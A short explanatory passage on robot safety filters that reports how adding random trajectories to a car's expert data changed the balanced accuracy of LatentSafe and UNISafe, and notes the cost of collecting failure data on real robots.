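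More data can reduce the conflict between caution and completing the task. Seo and colleagues added different numbers of random trajectories to the car's 1,000 expert trajectories and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the filter's accuracy on safe states and its accuracy on unsafe states. With 100 random trajectories, LatentSafe scored 75% and UNISafe scored 92%. With 500, both reached 97%, so treating unfamiliar states as unsafe no longer gave any advantage. But failures made up 6.7% of the larger data set, and that many failures are acceptable in a simulator but may not be on a real robot.
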